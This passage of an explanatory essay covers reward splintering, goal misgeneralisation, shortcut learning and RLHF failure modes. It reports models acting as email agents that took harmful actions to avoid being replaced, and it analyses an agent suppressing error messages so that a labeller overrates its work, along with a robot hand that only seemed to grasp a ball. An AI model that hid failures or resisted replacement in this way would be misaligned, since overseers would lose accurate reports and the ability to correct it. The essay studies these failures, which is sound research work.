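Armstrong's answer is to consider only natural refactorings, which are simple to define and approximately match the old reward on the old situations. A reward then splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring in the new model. "Red" and "cube" are both simple, so a red egg still splinters the reward. Another ordinary rube doesn't splinter it, because a definition like "red, except for this object" is not simple enough to count.

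He leaves open what counts as simple and how much error to tolerate, so he suggests talking about degrees of naturalness. Naturalness also depends on which features the model starts with. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be clumsy in terms of the difference from a standard temperature, and vice versa. In the AXRP interview, he says that some concepts have one clear extrapolation, some have several, and some are a mixture.

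A preference for simple rewards can also exclude the reward people want. Suppose the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave these two alone, so the intended reward applies to every object except them. This exception would be short enough to count as natural if there were a feature for "in the display case", but without that feature, a learner that looks for simple rules will take both objects out of the case.

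### Why the check has to start from the training environment

A chain of natural refactorings can hide a splintering. Armstrong shows this with two sets of features, colour alone and colour plus shape, and two environments. Red objects are always cubes in the training environment, but colour and shape are independent in the general environment.

If we start with colour alone in the training environment, the reward counts red objects. If we then move to the general environment without adding shape, the only natural way to extend the reward is to go on counting red objects. The reward then already applies to every object there, including the red eggs, so when we add shape, the natural refactoring is again to count red objects, and there is no splintering at either step.

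The reward splinters when we go directly from the first model to the last. The labels came from an environment in which red things were cubes, so "count red objects" and "count cubes" fit them equally well. So natural refactoring is not transitive, unlike ordinary refactoring, where a reward that keeps its values at each of two steps keeps them overall.

In the two-step route, the first step fixed the choice between colour and shape without any evidence. Shape wasn't in the model, so nobody noticed there was a choice. The same can happen to a sorting machine that gets a new colour camera one year and a shape sensor the next, if engineers compare each version only with the one before. Armstrong advises looking for splintering from a model of the training environment each time.

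This also works for features that neither labeller nor learner knew about in training. Suppose the learner later gains a metal detector. If all the rubes in the training environment contained palladium, the palladium count retrospectively becomes a compatible reward, and a red cube full of vanadium shows that it differs from the other compatible rewards. Somebody has to be able to find out what the training objects contained, and a log of their colours and shapes isn't enough for that, so it makes sense to keep a sample of the objects themselves (or, for other kinds of data, the raw recordings). A later section discusses whether the labeller would have wanted to follow the metal.

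### Four objects for four weights

If the reward really is a weighted sum of four features, four labelled objects are enough to fix the weights, provided their feature lists are linearly independent, meaning that none of the lists is a weighted sum of the others. The red objects from the earlier paired test will do (own calculation):

| Object | Red, cube, smooth, dark | Label from the colour rule | What follows |
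|---|---|---|---|
| smooth dark red cube | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | the weights sum to 1 |
| smooth dark red egg | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | $w_{\text{cube}} = 0$ |
| furred dark red cube | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | $w_{\text{smooth}} = 0$ |
| smooth glowing red cube | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | $w_{\text{dark}} = 0$, so $w_{\text{red}} = 1$ |

The training environment supplies the first object, so only three new ones are necessary, but each must add information that the other labels don't provide. For example, the feature vectors of a furred glowing red cube (1, 1, 0, 0) and a smooth dark blue egg (0, 0, 1, 1) add up to that of a rube. Once the rube and one of these two have labels, labelling the other adds no information.

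The learner can use a fifth object, the smooth dark blue cube, to test whether the reward is a weighted sum of the features. For any weighted sum, the scores of the four objects that differ from a rube in one feature must add up to three times the rube's score. The colour rule passes, with $0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. The rule "red *and* a cube" fails, with $0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. If the reward may combine features in any way, the learner needs labels for all sixteen kinds of object to determine it.

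The count of four also assumes that each label gives the exact value of the reward. A yes-or-no label shows only whether the score is above or below 0.5. For example, weights of 0.45 for red and 0.1 for each of the other features sort fifteen of the sixteen kinds correctly by colour and get only the furred glowing red egg wrong. For each of the fourteen kinds missing from training, some set of weights gets only that kind wrong, so a tester using yes-or-no labels would need labels for all fourteen. If the tester can assume that no feature counts against an object being a rube, two labels are enough, "rube" for the furred glowing red egg and "blegg" for the smooth dark blue cube. The first shows that red is sufficient on its own, and the second shows that the other three features together are not (own calculation).

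Demonstrations need stricter conditions than labels, because a person's actions reflect what they expect to happen later as well as what they value now. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for exactly recovering a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ linearly independent features. A matrix built from the experts' environments and the features must have rank $2|S| + d$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible states. This condition is easier to meet with fewer features, which is a reason to remove those that can't matter.

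If the reward is unrestricted and part of the state changes regardless of what the expert does, demonstrations can't identify the reward, however many experts we observe. For example, we can't learn how much a farmer values rain by watching what she does when it rains.

### When features separate only rarely

Algebraically, one correctly labelled red egg is enough to make the cube count incompatible with the labels. But training usually minimises an average error, and a rare object barely affects an average.

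Suppose that a colour rule and a shape rule give different labels for only 10 of 10,000 training objects, and that a labeller who sorts by colour makes a mistake 5% of the time. The colour rule will match about 9,500 of the labels and the shape rule about 9,491, so their overall accuracy is nearly the same. On the ten objects where the rules differ, the colour rule should match nine or ten labels and the shape rule none or one (own calculation). This evidence helps only if someone examines those ten objects separately or gives them more weight in training.

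Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning agents, which earn rewards by acting. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal. In a maze, for example, the true goal might be to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy to reach the corner where the cheese usually lies. A situation is distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible on the proxy and still fall short on the true goal by more than some amount $C$. The share of distinguishing situations is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in use. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training may stop once the agent's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

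If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. This is because an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In the conveyor belt example, if red eggs and blue cubes make up 1% of the training objects and the tolerance is 1%, a learner that sorts by shape passes. If they make up half the objects in use, it missorts half the objects. The theorem shows only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on which reward the learner tends to adopt, which the next section covers.

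The share that makes a difference varies a lot between experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on versions of CoinRun, a platform game with the coin at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved how often agents went for the coin in new levels, and more random placement helped further. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that agents coped with coins anywhere after training with the coin spread over the rightmost 20% of the level.

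Varying the target's position was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues let the target appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that "head for the upper right" remains a useful rule when the target is always somewhere near there, whereas "run to the end" is wrong when the coin is in the middle of a level.

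A high score in new situations can also mislead if many of those situations don't distinguish between the two goals. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still collected it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. An agent that only runs right will often bump into the coin on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage over its baseline may come from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

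Language-model developers have the same difficulty with preference data. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) simulates a population in which half the users want helpful answers and half want honest ones. If the more helpful answer is always the more honest one, a user's choices don't show which half they belong to, and guesses about this are wrong 50% of the time. The researchers trained models on data in which the correlation between helpfulness and honesty ranged from −1 to 0.7. All the models came close to the best achievable error rate, but errors increased with the correlation.

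Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training an agent to keep its regret low, where regret is the gap between what the agent achieves in a situation and the best it could have achieved there. An adversary searches for the mix of situations with the highest regret, and the agent trains on that mix rather than a fixed one. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary soon picks mazes where the cheese is far from the corner. They prove that any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the true goal, for every mix of the same situations. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this kind were better than ordinary training at preventing the agent from pursuing the proxy, though they did not always prevent it completely.

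The proof assumes that training can include the distinguishing situations and that the reward in them is reliable. In the factory example, this means that somebody can make red eggs and that the labeller labels them correctly despite never having had to judge one before.

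## Predicting which reward the learner will adopt

If nobody makes a red egg for the labeller to judge, many rewards fit the labels, but training still produces only one. Which one depends on the starting weights, how each training step changes them, and how strongly the input encodes each feature. For a simple enough learner, we can work out by hand which reward it will learn.

### A majority vote among four features

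Take the 0-or-1 features and the weighted sum from the last section, where any weights that sum to 1 fit every label. Suppose all four weights start at zero and the learner uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. With squared error, a step on an object with label $y$ changes weight $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)\,x_i$$

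where $\eta$ is a small step size. A blegg has four zeros, so it changes nothing. A rube has four ones, so it changes all four weights by the same amount. The weights therefore stay equal and settle at 1/4 each. The table shows how this learner sorts the sixteen kinds of object, with right and wrong judged by colour (own calculation).

| Other features typical of a rube | Kinds of each colour | Score if red | Sorted as | Score if blue | Sorted as |
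|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | rube (right) | 0.75 | rube (wrong) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | rube (right) | 0.5 | tie |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | tie | 0.25 | blegg (right) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | blegg (wrong) | 0 | blegg (right) |

The learner gets 8 kinds right, ties on 6 and gets 2 wrong. It would do equally well if we judged it by shape, texture or luminance instead of colour, because it takes a majority vote in which all four features count equally.

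Suppose the shape sensor reads 3 for a cube instead of 1, and still reads 0 for an egg. Each step then changes the shape weight three times as much as each other weight, and the weights settle at 3/12 for shape and 1/12 for each other feature. Shape now supplies $3/12 \times 3 = 9/12$ of a rube's score, and colour supplies 1/12. Every cube scores at least 9/12 and every egg at most 3/12, so the learner sorts purely by shape. Judged by colour, it gets eight of the sixteen kinds wrong (own calculation).

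A factor smaller than 3 can have the same effect. If the shape input is $a$ for a cube, shape contributes $a^2/(a^2+3)$ of the score, so it outweighs the other three features combined once $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. An engineer who chooses the units for a sensor may not realise that the choice can also determine which reward the learner adopts. Putting all the inputs on the same scale restores the majority vote, but that still isn't the labeller's rule.

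Some learners instead choose the weights that fit the labels and have the smallest sum of absolute values. With the strong shape sensor, such a learner puts all its weight on shape. With equal sensors, this rule doesn't favour any one of "count red objects", "count cubes" and the majority vote, because the absolute values of the weights sum to 1 in each case (own calculation).

The starting point matters too. If the weights start at $w_0$ and a rube's readings are $x$, gradient descent ends at

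$$w = w_0 + \frac{1 - x\cdot w_0}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x$$

which is the closest set of weights to the start that fits the labels. Armstrong's backward reward, with its weight of −1 on redness, already fits them. A learner that starts there makes no errors in training, so it never moves.

### Availability and predictive power

Neural networks are harder to analyse, but how strongly a feature shows up in the input matters for them too. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets in which they could vary the two independently.

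Each example had a core feature, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that was at most as reliable. The researchers made a feature more available by scaling up its signal in the 100-number input. They could also make a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which the model would then have to undo. They measured the bias by comparing how much a trained model relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would.

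When both features were equally reliable, models favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less reliable. For instance, a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the signal strength produced a clear bias, which grew with the number of layers in the network. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, an image classifier also favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one was more reliable.

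Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models, such as weighted sums, were relatively unbiased. Their result differs from the strong shape sensor example because their two features sometimes disagreed. A linear learner that sees enough disagreements can compensate for a feature with three times the signal by giving it a third of the weight, and end up with the same rule. On the conveyor belt, colour and shape never disagree, so the learner has no examples that would correct for the scale. If the labeller also judged the three extra red objects from the last section, the learner would find the colour rule at any scale, provided it trained for long enough. Stopping early could still leave a bias, since a feature with three times the signal is learned nine times as fast when the features vary independently (own calculation).

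The paper uses several approximations to derive a rule for networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's signal strength and $\mu$ is its average distance from the dividing line between the classes. More reliable features have a larger $\mu$. Reliabilities of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu = 1.28$ and $1.04$, so the network would start to favour the less reliable feature once its signal was about 24% stronger (own calculation). The rule gives only the direction of the bias, which could be tiny at that point.

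Similarly, a network trained to recognise types of bird in photographs relied on the background more than the background's reliability justified. It became better at recognising birds against mismatched backgrounds when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

Availability also depends partly on simplicity. Earlier work that Hermann and colleagues review found that networks favour features linearly related to the label, sometimes over more reliable features whose relation to the label is complicated. Armstrong's natural refactorings also favour simple rules, but the two kinds of simplicity can differ. "Cube" is a short description in English, but a network that receives pixels has to compute it from edges, while "red" may be a single number in its input.

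Measuring availability in an existing dataset is harder than setting it in an artificial one. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation with the true label, so the measure doesn't cleanly separate availability from reliability. It can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

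### Yellow lines, yellow gems and colour channels

An early experiment shows how easily people can misjudge which features are available. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went for the gem, apparently because they had learned the colour rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the reason by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first noticed that people had been viewing the images at 512 × 512 pixels, while the software shrank them to 64 × 64 for the agents. At the smaller size, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The two objects were also slightly different shades of yellow.

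They removed these differences and used a smaller maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the shrinking did not fully explain this preference. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

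The way computers store colour seems to explain this. Yellow has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. An agent that uses the red channel can find a yellow gem but not a green line. An agent that uses the green channel can find both, and then the line's shape may determine which one it pursues.

To test this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. Their choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So the channel explains much, but not all, of what had looked like a preference for colour over shape.

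Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Their training differed only in the random seed.

The linear learner suggests why seeds matter. Two equally strong channels would get equal weight if the weights started at zero, but a network starts from random weights, and small initial differences can persist when training on the labels doesn't correct them. A designer who knew only the reward and the training mazes could not have predicted which channel a given agent would use.

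### Forecasting from the whole training history

Later work moved from explaining such preferences to predicting them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents were then trained in a second stage with a different object. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 108 such training histories, and one on each of another 190 that added objects that earned no reward.

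The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had been rewarded for. Each agent's choices largely followed a single ranking of the objects. The researchers fitted one score per object to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

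Shapes generally influenced these agents more than colours did, and the cross was the strongest feature. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Agents often retained what they learned in the first stage after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important to the agent, and the second goal's new feature became less important than it would have been otherwise.

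Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the 4.8 million parameters of a real agent, they simulate ten numbers, $w$, from which the model calculates how much the agent values each feature. If $\phi$ lists the features of an object, its value is $\phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. The model assumes that an agent is more likely to reach objects of higher value. Training on a goal then changes $w$ to approximately

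$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi$$

where $1/\tau$ is the value the goal has by the end of the stage. This has the same form as the formula for the conveyor belt learner. Each stage makes the smallest change that gives the new goal its full value, and whatever the agent already valued stays unless it gets in the way.

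Suppose, for example, that all features are equally easy to learn, don't affect one another and start at zero, and that each goal ends with a value of 1 (own calculation).

| Training | Value of red | Value of cube | Value of egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| red egg only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| red cube, then red egg | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| red egg, then red cube | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the red egg starts the second stage with a value of 1/2 because it is red. Redness and egg shape each gain half of the remaining 1/2. The agent ends up valuing a blue cube twice as much as a blue egg, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching an egg. If the goals had been a red cube and a blue egg, which share no feature, their order would have made no difference.

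The fitted version also gives sensible results for the red cross and the red diamond. With the starting values at zero, it attributes 67% of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's (calculated here from the published matrix).

To test the method's predictions, the researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value to three-quarters of the training histories, then predicted the behaviour of the remaining agents. The loss in this table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better.

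| Prediction method | Loss on held-out histories | Loss on two-stage histories after fitting only to one-stage histories |
|---|---|---|
| latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing the earlier stage clearly helps. Knowing the order helps much less, and on the held-out histories the improvement is within the margin of error. Even a model that fits feature values directly to each agent's behaviour has a loss of 0.125, so on the data used for fitting, latent policy gradients achieve nearly 90% of the possible improvement over equal odds (own calculation).

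The method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Ignoring the chance that the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.0%. Both figures come from the data used for fitting, but the loss was barely higher on held-out histories.

These results come from one network design and one training algorithm in one kind of maze, with a single seed per agent. The 2023 experiments showed that results can differ a lot between seeds. Early training also does not always have a lasting influence, as Malhotra and colleagues found with networks trained to favour shape.

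### High test scores and bad rewards

The maze agents received their reward from the environment, whereas some learners have to infer it from labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show why testing an inferred reward on labels the learner hasn't seen can fail to reveal that the reward is bad. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, each between two attempts at a simulated robot task. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the researchers knew exactly what the learner should have found. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

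| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad robot a higher score than the good one, so poor training of the robots did not cause the failure.

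In nearly all attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward depended on the signed difference between their positions. The two measures agree in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed difference keeps falling, below zero, so a spoon behind the patient's head gets a higher learned reward than one in the mouth. The signed difference is also a simpler function of the robot's input than the distance, which fits the preference for linear features.

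The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joints were slightly correlated with high reward in training, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the model's accuracy on new comparisons, but the robot could get a high score from it by spinning faster than in any labelled attempt. The majority-vote learner on the conveyor belt would have the same problem if smoothness could go above 1. An agent could polish a furred, glowing blue egg to a smoothness of 5 and score 5/4, more than a real rube scores (own calculation).

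Removing features that played no part in the true reward helped the reaching robot a lot, and its performance fell almost steadily as the researchers put them back. Removing such features didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was a version of one that mattered. Hiding a relevant feature, the food on the spoon, from the reward model was worse still. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, even though a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food.

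The scratching task suggests that access to the right information isn't always enough either. A correct scratch depends on a combination of contact, movement and force, all of which the reward model could observe. More data and larger networks didn't solve the task, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place improved performance drastically. This is another example of the effect of availability, since the combination was present in the original input but was too hard to extract.

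The researchers also could not use test accuracy to rank the rewards. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. When the researchers penalised the robot for straying from the situations in the training data, its performance got even worse.

The labels and tasks were artificial, but the chatbot reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had a related problem with length and flattery.

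### Explaining the labels to the learner

A designer who can't change the examples may still be able to change what the learner learns from them. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to pick the odd object out of a group. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

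Agents that got no explanations tended to choose by colour. Other agents had to predict a sentence explaining each choice during training, and it always mentioned the same feature, for example by saying that the object was uniquely green. These agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whether it was colour, shape or texture. The reward was the same in every condition, and the agents needed no explanations during the test. The researchers trained only three agents per condition.

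The conveyor belt would be a harder case. In the odd-one-out task, the correct object was always unique in all three ways, but green objects had different shapes in different episodes, so the agents could learn what "green" meant. A learner that hears "because it is red" only about red cubes can't tell whether "red" means the colour or the shape, so it would have to learn the word somewhere else first.

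Language models have already learned such words from other text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they wanted to train a model on conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable things or American things, or might just like cream cheese.

Before this training, the researchers gave one copy of a model documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and gave another copy documents that explained them by attachment to America. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese training, so the full effect seems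 to have required both the reasons and the examples.

The effect was similar in a more serious test, where models acting as company email agents could do something harmful to avoid being replaced. Teaching the reasons first and then training on good examples cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. When trained on very many examples that included written reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents that taught the reasons.

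Not every kind of early training has this effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), one model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well in fictional scenarios, and another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly. The two models differed on questions close to those scenarios. After further training in reasoning, they showed no consistent difference in more realistic conversations or tasks.

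OpenAI's result doesn't contradict the cheese result, because OpenAI used stories about AI behaviour instead of reasons for particular examples, and left out the later training on good behaviour. But it means a designer can't assume an explanation will still have an effect after several more stages of training.

### What a forecast is worth before training

Before training a linear learner, we can calculate exactly which reward it will learn if we know its inputs and starting point. For a network, we can make a rougher forecast by listing the features that fit the labels and checking which are strong in the input, simple to compute from it, or already important from earlier training.

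General rules about which features a learner will prefer are less reliable. Learners preferred colour in the odd-one-out task and shape in the mazes of Brown and Young, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of an apparent preference for colour to a single channel. Each result depends partly on the images and on the network that processes them, so a forecast has to start from the input the learner receives, which may differ from what the designer sees on a screen.

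Latent policy gradients are more precise, but they need data from already-trained agents. The researchers fitted 57 numbers to the behaviour of 298 agents. This approach makes sense when small training runs take little compute and resemble the large one. Nobody has shown that numbers fitted to small maze agents would work for a different kind of system.

Even a good forecast describes a training procedure, not the learner that one run produces. A few runs with different seeds will show whether the outcome varies a lot, but will usually miss rare cases. If one run in 500 produces an odd learner, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 1,500 runs (own calculation). Testing the learner that will be used takes far less work. On the conveyor belt, this means showing it the fourteen kinds of object missing from training, starting with a red egg.

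## When the label stands for something the labeller cannot see

In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand trained on people's feedback on videos only seemed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the evaluators mistook this for a real grasp and approved, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

The red cube full of vanadium is a similar case. Even with labels for all fourteen kinds of object missing from training, the learner would learn only that the labeller labels by colour, not that colour stands in for the metal.

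### Learning how good things look

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward to people's comparisons and then train a system to maximise it. In their model, the system produces a sequence of events $s$ with a total reward, or return, of $G(s)$. The labeller sees only an observation $o = O(s)$, such as a video or a log file. From this they form a belief $B(s' \mid o)$, the probability that the events behind the observation were $s'$. They judge the observation by its expected return

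$$G_B(o) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\,G(s')$$

and prefer $o$ to $o'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta[G_B(o) - G_B(o')])$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

Standard RLHF leaves out the belief and treats each choice as a judgement of the events themselves. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = G_B(O(s))$$

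up to a constant. This is how good the events look to the labeller, so a system trained on it will make things look good even at the expense of what the labeller wants.

Suppose an object on the conveyor belt is worth 1 to the labeller if it contains palladium and 0 if it contains vanadium. The labeller thinks a red object contains palladium with probability 0.9 and a blue one with probability 0.1. The labeller then values every red object at 0.9 and every blue one at 0.1, whatever is inside (own calculation).

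Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each sequence of events:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)) \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

For a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the averages of these errors, $J(\pi)$ is the average true return, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average apparent return. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, and overjustification if its $\bar E^-$ and $J$ are both lower.

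A machine that paints blue vanadium eggs red is an example of deceptive inflation, which by definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Each egg's apparent value rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while its true value stays at 0.

Overjustification would occur if a machine sawed open red palladium cubes to show the labeller the metal, at a cost of 0.05 per cube. An intact cube is worth 1 but looks worth 0.9. Sawing it makes both its actual and apparent value 0.95, so the labeller's estimate improves but the factory loses money (own calculations). The paper's example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, which tells the adviser more but leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

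The paper's main theorem is that standard RLHF can go wrong only in these two ways. It assumes that observations are deterministic. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest possible true return but not the highest apparent return, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy with the highest apparent return but not the highest true return. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. This follows from the definitions, because

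$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must rise. Either $\bar E^+$ rises (deceptive inflation) or $\bar E^-$ falls (overjustification). The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

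A limited view doesn't cause the failure by itself. If the labeller knew exactly which policy the system followed and reasoned perfectly about its effects, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. For example, a labeller who knew that the machine painted everything red would stop treating redness as a sign of palladium. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since labellers rarely know so much about the system.

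### An installation that fails quietly

The paper's main worked example is an AI agent that must install a graphics driver and then, if worthwhile, a package called CUDA that needs the driver. The labeller sees only a log of the results. The agent can try to install CUDA normally or add a command that suppresses error messages, in which case a failure leaves nothing in the log.

The driver alone is worth 1 and the driver with CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or $-4-r$ if the agent hid the failure, where $r$ is how much the labeller dislikes hidden failures. CUDA installs successfully with probability $p$. When the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the labeller assigns probability $p_H$ to the agent having hidden a failure and $1-p_H$ to it never having tried to install CUDA.

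| What the agent does after installing the driver | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | $1$ | $1 - p_H(5+r)$ |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | $11 - 15(1-p)$ | $11 - 15(1-p)$ |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | $11 - (1-p)(15+r)$ | $11 - (1-p)[10 + p_H(5+r)]$ |

The next table applies these formulas to two cases from the paper's experiments, both with $r = 1$ (own calculation).

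| What the agent does | True return, $p = 0.5$ | Apparent return, $p = 0.5$, $p_H = 0.5$ | True return, $p = 0.1$ | Apparent return, $p = 0.1$, $p_H = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the agent should try it and log any error, but hiding errors looks better to the labeller. The labeller overestimates the policy that hides errors by 1.5 on average, which makes this deceptive inflation. When CUDA has only a 10% chance, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious labeller would probably think the short log hid a failure. In this case of overjustification, the agent tries CUDA openly and most likely fails, but gets a better rating than if it had stopped.

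A more suspicious labeller would solve the first problem, because hiding errors looks better than logging them only if $p_H$ is below $5/(5+r)$, a threshold of 5/6 here. But if $p$ is below 1/3, no amount of suspicion gets the agent to stop. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, by $p(10 + p_H(5+r))$, because a hidden failure produces the same log as stopping and a success produces a much better one.

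In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install a package called NumPy, whose installer is silent when it succeeds. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which the labeller would rather not read. If the labeller readily assumes that silence means success, the agent stops after Python and gets credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. If the labeller is sceptical, the agent installs NumPy with the detailed log. When the installation has an even chance of success and the detailed log carries a penalty of 1, the agent switches between these two behaviours at the point where the labeller gives a silent success a probability of 0.3. In both cases, it would have been best to install NumPy without the detailed log.

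These examples show how the failure can happen, but not how common it is in real systems. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people into overestimating the models' performance when those people had too little time or expertise to evaluate answers and code.

### When the reward leaves out something valuable

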